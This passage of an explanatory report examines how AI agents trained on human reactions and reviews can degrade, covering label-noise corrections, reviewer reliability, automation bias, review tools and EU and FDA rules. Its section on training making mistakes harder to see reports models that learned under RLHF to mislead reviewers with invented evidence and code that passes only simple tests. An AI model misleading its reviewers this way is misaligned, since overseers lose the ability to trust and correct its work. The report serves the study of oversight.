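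Four of its five agents scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the upper bound of about 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four later fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than agents that judged themselves. Only 2–10% of their lessons over the 60 days were failures, so bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline.

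They may have had too few lessons, about two a day compared with 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. But agents in the earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would show whether having so few lessons is enough to cause the fading.

### When the customer can't see the result

WebShop's simulated users knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also used τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. There, 80% of the lessons were failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the agent. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly, and the reading model accepted the attempt with 99% confidence.

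The reading model had understood these customers correctly. They were satisfied, but they didn't know that the agent had failed.

Before any training, the model that reads customers' reactions detected approval more often after failed airline tasks (30%) than after successful ones (6%). Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and customers probably don't thank an agent for refusing. Reading more reactions would reinforce this systematic bias.

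After 30 days of training on reactions, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. With training on true outcomes, it rose from 28% to 35%. Across all three kinds of customer-service task, success fell from 23% to 4% with reactions and from 23% to 13% with true outcomes. There were only three runs of each kind, so that difference could be chance, and no comparison run without training.

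### How few failures are too many?

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, agents with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). However, the relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed can only produce failures. Among agents that judged themselves, the share of failures hardly differed between good and bad runs.

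The first night gives better evidence because every agent started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop agents trained with a reading model, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining one never accepted a lesson. There were at most six lessons that night, so a single failure could make up most of the training.

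A company that trains on thousands of cases at a time would be less vulnerable to one bad lesson, but no less vulnerable to a bias that affects every case. Kongsilp's users were all simulated, and the models had only 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters; a larger model might judge its own work better. The comparison with true outcomes isn't perfectly fair either, because on WebShop, with the other judges, the agent got a second try after a failure and was trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts. This may explain some of the gap.

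### Correcting for random flips

If developers know how often labels flip at random, they can correct for it. In the opening example, the correct reply wins 68% of comparisons after 20% of the labels have flipped. Without the flips, it would have won (0.68 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40), or 80%. This is the same calculation as the sensitivity and specificity correction for an automatic judge, with both rates at 80%.

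Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into the training loss:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss for the pair as labeled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. Suppose the model scores the correct reply 1.0 higher than the wrong one, which gives a loss of 0.31 if the label is right. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is flipped. The average over such pairs is 0.80 × (−0.02) + 0.20 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the loss with correct labels. The correction cancels the effect of label errors on average but doesn't make any individual label more reliable.

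The corrected method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as training on correct labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. In a test on writing positive film reviews, with 40% of labels flipped, the corrected method scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. Ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels scored 0.88.

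The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, and it makes systematic errors worse. When 40% of reviewers are biased, the correct reply wins 48% of comparisons. A developer who mistook the bias for a 40% rate of random flips would adjust the 48% to (0.48 − 0.40)/0.20, or 40%, and train the agent to favor the wrong reply more strongly.

Other methods try to find out which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes one that predicts the chance of a flip from features of the pair, such as length, which works only if those features really explain the errors. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, instead reduce the weight of labels that the partly trained model strongly contradicts. They flipped labels at random and compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original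 labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good:

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Corrected loss, given the true flip rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Weighting each label | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Weighting each label worked best in this table, and it doesn't require knowing the flip rate. It also scored 52.8 when no labels were flipped, so the added noise doesn't explain all of its lead. A reward model judged all these comparisons, and the trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

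The results were much worse when the errors followed a pattern. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues flipped labels according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The error, measured as how far each method's estimate pointed away from the true preference, was 0.15 with correct labels, 0.59 with ordinary DPO and 0.57 with their own method, the best they tested. Weighting assumes that most labels are right and that the first round of training moves the model in roughly the right direction. If most of the staff wrongly apply the standard policy to flexible bookings, the model will learn their mistake, and the method will discount the labels of the few who know better.

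Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that when the reward gap is 1.39 and a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not, even a method that knows the true gap will be wrong 20% of the time about whether the label was flipped. To do better on such close calls, a company needs several people to judge the same reply.

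### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

When several people judge the same items, their patterns of agreement can show who is reliable even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records:

1. Guess the true status of each item, for example by majority vote.
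2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each reviewer passes good items and fails bad ones.
3. Guess again, giving more influence to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Here is a simplified example in which each reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad drafts. Ana agrees with Ben on 68% of refund drafts and with Carl on 68%, while Ben and Carl agree on only 58%. If their errors are independent, a pair's agreement depends on both people's accuracy:

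$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The left side is 0.36 for each of Ana's pairs and 0.16 for Ben and Carl. So Ana's value of $2p-1$ is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.36 / 0.16}$, or 0.9, and her accuracy is 95%. Ben's and Carl's are 70%. (The equations would also fit if all three were wrong that often, so the method has to assume that reviewers are usually right.)

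Now Ana fails a draft that Ben and Carl pass. Majority vote would pass it. The Dawid-Skene model, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) set out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, multiplies the probabilities of the three verdicts under each possibility. If half of all drafts are bad, the chance that this one is bad is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.70} \approx 0.78$$

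So Ana is probably right. The benefit is largest when some reviewers are very poor. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them deliberately misleading. With three labels per item, the Dawid-Skene method was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the misleading ones, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank from 7.0 points to 3.3.

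Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the method to prepare training data from 227 annotators and also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agreed. With DPO, this raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The reliability estimates were also unstable for people who had labeled only a few items, which would be a problem for support workers who label drafts occasionally.

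The method depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carl learned from the same outdated policy sheet and now always give the same verdict. Each is still right 70% of the time and still agrees with Ana on 68% of drafts, but the same calculation now gives Ben and Carl an accuracy of 100% and Ana 68%. The method would then overrule Ana, the best reviewer, whenever Ben and Carl repeated their shared mistake.

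*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise warns that when automatic judges agree on a false claim, their agreement can look like evidence that it is true. *JABER* (2026) describes a system that keeps estimating, as new judgments come in, both whether a label is correct and whether its judges share a bias. A consistency filter like Airbnb's wouldn't catch a shared mistake, but checking a few drafts against the written policy would.

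The Dawid-Skene method also assumes that each item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) therefore describes it as unsuitable where disagreement is information worth keeping. For example, two experienced workers can reasonably disagree about how warmly to apologize, whereas the size of a refund has one right answer.

### Abstaining and replaying old lessons

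Abstaining when a reaction is unclear reduces the share of wrong lessons, but it also leaves the agent with fewer lessons overall. Suppose the reading model from the earlier calculation became stricter and accepted 45% of successes and 2% of failures. Failures would fall from 34% of the lessons to 9%, but the agent would get only about a third as many lessons. This works only if people who react clearly also know whether the task succeeded. The airline customer clearly thanked the agent even though the flights hadn't been cancelled, so no confidence threshold would have kept that lesson out. For such tasks, the company has to check the database.

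Abstention, like Airbnb's rule of keeping only adopted drafts, may favor easy cases. Even when all the lessons are correct, they can overrepresent some tasks. In the τ²-Bench runs that used true outcomes, about three-quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often. The larger model's success on phone-support tasks, which it never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%.

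Replay, which mixes old examples into each round of training, is the usual way to preserve earlier skills. It depends on the old examples being correct and covering the skills worth keeping. Kongsilp's agents replayed their 150 most recent training examples every night, but this didn't prevent the slow fading. It also didn't help the agent that had learned from a polite give-up, because that agent kept replaying its bad examples for 60 days. Kongsilp suggests balancing replay across different skills but hasn't tested it. For a refund agent, a fixed set of checked cases would be safer than recent ones, as long as it included flexible bookings, standard bookings and refunds the agent should refuse.

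The same kind of checked cases, kept out of training, can show when to reject an update. Kongsilp's agents started each day with the latest adapter even after their scores had dropped almost to zero overnight. Restoring the previous adapter and deleting that night's lessons would probably have stopped these sudden collapses. Slow declines would be harder to catch, because the agents that faded slowly lost less than a point a day on average, which is easy to miss on a 50-task test. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier, as well as with yesterday's, would make the decline visible.

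## How reliable are professionals as reviewers of an agent's work?

Calibration sets, corrections and checked cases all depend on people who can tell good work from bad, usually professionals such as support staff, doctors or engineers. But professionals often disagree about the same piece of work, and sometimes they all miss the same mistake.

### How often do experts agree?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable professionals are as reviewers across 44 occupations. OpenAI collected tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

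A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. The average was 70.8%. Two graders who flipped coins and never declared a tie would score 50%, which puts the experts about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

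Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If the human's work wins 90% of comparisons, two graders who each pick it at random 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so experts comparing their work today probably agree less often. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because some models had a recognizable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

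In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians judge a narrower question, whether a response meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, physicians who graded the same response disagreed. They passed 77% of responses overall, and two physicians passing responses at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. This gives a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of a little under 0.4.

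Differences in strictness between graders explain very little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation and the particular case for the other 81.8%, although this last figure includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreements about them.

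Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Some disagreement is therefore avoidable. For example, two support workers are more likely to agree about a refund if both can see the booking's rate. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would not prevent most disagreements.

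These figures are not unusual for expert work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75.3% overall and 48% on borderline cases. The 89% agreement on agents' steps reported earlier came from trained annotators who followed detailed shared rules.

### Error or a different standard?

If two support workers disagree about the amount of a refund, at least one of them is wrong, but they may disagree about the apology only because their standards differ.

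Experts seem to agree more on what is correct than on what is significant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists judged comments from reviews of research papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Significance had three possible answers and correctness only two, which exaggerates the gap. The gap remained under Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement (0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance). Cohen's kappa showed no such gap (0.28 and 0.31), because it drops when nearly all items get the same verdict.

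People can also accept the same answer for different reasons. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators each wrote their own grading criteria for a set of business questions. All three approved every question and its solution, but their lists, which averaged 10.7 criteria, differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

The agreement rate alone can't show which kind of disagreement a company has. Here are two invented explanations for GDPval's 70.8%, ignoring ties:

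- Every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it 82% of the time.
- The experts never make a mistake, but 82% of them put accuracy first and 18% put presentation first, and in these comparisons the two standards favor different outputs.

Experts may disagree because they make mistakes or because they apply different standards, and the agreement rate can be the same either way. If the disagreements come from independent mistakes, a majority vote of three experts raises accuracy from 82% to 91%. If they come from different standards, the vote usually removes the minority's standard from the data, and an agent trained on the result never learns that some customers would have preferred the other reply.

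One way to tell careless errors from differences in standards is to ask the same reviewers to grade some of the same work again a few weeks later. Careless errors tend to change between gradings, while standards mostly stay the same. HealthBench has only one verdict from each physician on each case, so its data can't be used for this comparison.

A majority vote can discard the only correct verdict when most reviewers make the same mistake, so a company should check questions of fact against the policy before relying on a vote.

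Averages hide disagreement in a similar way. In *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six experienced software testers agreed only moderately when they rated the same bug reports, but an automatic judge agreed strongly with their average ratings. That result is useful, but a developer who saw only that would not know that the testers disagreed with each other.

OpenAI's newer test, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), deals with disagreements earlier. At least three physicians write and revise the grading criteria for each example over three phases, so they can settle disputes by discussion. This takes longer than a vote but can reveal that one physician knows something the others don't.

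### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. It can lead reviewers to agree with each other because they all trusted the machine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, then scored the answers:

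| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the damage in the faulty cases was about twice these averages. The damage occurred even though physicians could choose whether to consult the AI. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

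The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from the help that correct advice gave the first group rather than from harm to the second. Other research suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice significantly reduced accuracy compared with no advice.

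The largest effects come from a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
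| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the faulty cases wrong.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But about 7% of the time, experts who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other areas of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of these reversals might have happened without the AI, since a person's estimates can vary from week to week.

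Physicians resisted an AI's wrong advice better than laypeople did in a study of skin disease by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people used an AI that explained its diagnoses in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

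Knowing the result of a decision doesn't always help people correct it. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians kept trusting an AI's classifications even though the results of a treatment contradicted them. In the second experiment, the physicians didn't notice that the treatment had no effect.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot helped some specialists. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of specialists without it, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments. However, this comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a serious mistake by the chatbot.

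Professionals also reject correct work. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. It also describes research in which adding a human check made results worse when the AI alone was better than people. For an agent that learns from its reviewers, a wrong rejection does as much harm as a wrong approval, because it teaches the agent to avoid a correct answer.

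Most experiments that test reviewers with planted errors are in medicine. In law, the clearest evidence comes from court cases such as *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm in 2023 for submitting citations that ChatGPT had invented. Such cases show that lawyers miss errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Checking that the work is there

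Someone reviewing an agent's work has more to check than a single diagnosis. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. Everyone assigned the same task saw the same recorded run, and every run contained an error. In some sessions participants had only the chat, with its progress list and the final files. In others they also had a graph of the agent's steps, which they could open to see each step's inputs and outputs.

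With the chat alone, participants noticed that the task had failed in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). With the graph, they noticed in 15 of 23 (65%). How they checked made a large difference:

| What participants did | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| No checking observed | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the graph | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both but didn't compare them | 4 of 8 |
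| Compared different sources, such as the request and the output | 17 of 23 |

People who looked only at the output often confirmed that it existed without checking whether it was correct. One participant accepted a faulty CV screening because the folder held three CVs and the spreadsheet had three entries. Another didn't check the final sheet because it was long.

The graph helped participants find errors most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the agent failed to write nonfiction books to a third sheet, and participants could see that the graph had only two branches. In another, the agent sent the relevant articles to the place meant for the irrelevant ones. Five of six participants with the graph noticed this, compared with one of six without it. The graph helped less when the agent had treated a fictional town as European, because every step looked normal. The hardest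 error to find was in a task where the agent read the existing customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates. Nobody found it from the chat, and only two of six found it with the graph.

The refund case would be hard in the same way. The graph would show a booking lookup, a policy search and a draft, with nothing missing. To find the mistake, the worker would have to compare the "flexible" rate in one step with the policy in another.

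Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, and the results can't show whether the graph also causes false alarms. Participants also chose how to check, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, Wu and colleagues give a plausible reason to show reviewers the request, the evidence and the output side by side.

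Better tools don't guarantee that people will give feedback. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows several agents' work as a flowchart, lets users comment on each output, and uses an automatic judge to look for errors. Eight people used it to repair faulty workflows. They preferred it to ordinary logs and liked the flowchart best, but they used the comment feature less than the other features and rated it the least useful. Sessions lasted only 20 minutes, probably too short for users to see their comments take effect. The study asked users for their opinions but didn't measure how many errors they found.

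Some participants also copied the judge's explanations into their own changes. One said the judge's feedback was sometimes "more thorough than my own." If a company stored those changes as human corrections, part of its human feedback would come from a model.

### How often do people approve an agent's actions?

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

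Users who approve most actions may still be reviewing them carefully. If 3 of every 100 requested actions are harmful and users reject 7, those 7 could include all 3 harmful actions or none of them. To find out, somebody has to check the actions users approved. When users have turned off approval prompts, developers shouldn't count the completed actions as approvals.

### Training can make mistakes harder to see

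Reviewers face another problem when the agent has learned from people like them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with rewards based on human approval to answer questions about long texts and to write short programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge the results.

After the model was trained, people approved its answers more often, but the answers were no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading task and 18 for programming. In the reading task, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read, and faulty code that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to run.

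Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but training rewarded whatever reviewers approved, as in the experiment with failed bookings. The models were small by today's standards and the reviewers worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect in a current workplace is uncertain. But these conditions are common, and a support worker with thirty cases waiting has even less time than the reviewers had.

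In Xu's study, explanations helped laypeople when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern among clinicians, in which nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight they give to AI advice without necessarily changing their ability to tell good advice from bad. A written justification is therefore poor protection against mistakes unless it points to something the reviewer can check, such as the policy page for flexible bookings.

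### Why do careful people miss mistakes?

**Anchoring.** People give too much weight to the first answer they see. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final answer. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumor cells, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way toward outside advice, while general practitioners in a cancer-risk study moved 54% of the way toward an AI's. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's.

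Moving toward good advice is sensible, but a worker who sees the draft first never forms an initial estimate and has only the agent's €120 in mind. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced consumers' opinions of products more when they came before user reviews than after, while the order hardly changed the influence of the reviews themselves. In Xu's study, even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

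In the pathology experiment, time limits made the errors caused by automation bias larger but no more frequent. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time. People also defer more to an output when it takes more work to check independently. Long agent runs are therefore especially risky, because checking them can take longer than doing the task.

Junior staff are more likely to accept wrong advice, and experts are more likely to reject good advice. A company that takes most of its verdicts from junior staff may therefore train its agent on too many wrong approvals, and one that relies on senior staff may get too many wrong rejections. In the pathology experiment, reliance also varied with confidence. People who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

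**Fear of blame** could make people either more or less likely to accept an agent's work. A worker who sends the agent's draft can blame the software if it is wrong, while one who overrides it has to defend the decision alone. But a doctor who must sign a report may reject anything unusual. There is much less evidence on blame than on time pressure or seniority, and the effect probably depends on what happened to the last person who made a mistake.

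People are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the mammography and ChatGPT experiments, 30% to 50% of cases contained planted errors, far more than a good agent would make. Reviewers of real agent work may therefore miss a larger share of errors, and as an agent improves, its remaining mistakes become more likely to get through.

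The people who give feedback may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 20 experienced support workers fix most drafts without comment and each rate only one case in 50, while 10 new workers each rate one in five. If everyone handles the same number of cases, the new workers give about 83% of the ratings. A company can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the cases, but only if it records who gave each rating and the experienced workers rate enough cases to represent their views.

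### Which remedies work?

The evidence most directly supports asking people to judge before they see the agent's answer. In the refund case, the software could show the worker the booking and the policy, ask her for the amount, and then reveal the agent's draft. If both amounts are €240, she sends the draft. If the draft has €120 instead, she knows something needs checking. Her first answer is also a better training label, because the agent couldn't have influenced it.

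For *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practiced checking health claims, with some seeing the evidence before the AI's answer and others seeing the answer first. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence first were no better at judging new claims alone, and possibly slightly worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because the experiment tested what people learned. It couldn't test whether they would catch a mistake, since the AI's answers during practice were always correct.

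Judging first takes time, and reviewers can't redo a forty-step run before reviewing it. A company could ask them to judge first only on the most important decisions, such as the refund amount, and on a random sample of complete cases.

A second reviewer helps more if their judgment is independent of the first's. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of mistakes. If they miss them independently, only 9% get past both. But if 20% of mistakes are so well hidden that everyone misses them, and the rest of each reviewer's misses are independent, about 21% get past both. A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval will probably catch even fewer mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure but doesn't test it. At least two practitioners grade human and AI work in random order without knowing who produced it, and a third settles disagreements. If the graders' agreement (kappa)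 is below 0.6, the company revises the grading criteria instead of drawing conclusions about the AI.

Planted errors are the best way to measure how much reviewers miss. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a travel company plants 50 drafts with wrong refunds in its workers' queues and they catch 35, their catch rate is about 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. If they also correctly reject 70 real drafts in the same period, the agent probably made about 100 mistakes (70/0.70), of which about 30 reached customers. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The software has to stop the planted drafts before they go out, and exclude them and the workers' verdicts on them from the data on the agent's performance.

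Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, again with errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other physicians', although the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which part of the warning worked, and a traffic light helps only if the other models don't make the same mistake as the agent.

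Another approach is to hide the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more missed problems (false negatives). A company that tries this should therefore measure missed problems separately from overall accuracy.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act generally also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

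Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, known in the Act as "feedback loops". For example, an agent might draft a wrong decision, get a hurried approval and then train on that approval. Under Article 43, changes that the supplier planned and documented before the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

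These rules apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, so they would not normally cover a refund agent. The rules were due to apply to the uses listed in the Act from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the legislators moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

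The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on scans from a new type of machine.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the training method, the tests each update must pass and how it will reach users.
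3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new review. The plan depends on accurate verdicts for testing the updates. If clinicians produced those verdicts by approving the device's own output, the test would count any mistakes they missed as correct answers. A manufacturer can avoid this by collecting verdicts from clinicians who haven't seen the device's output.
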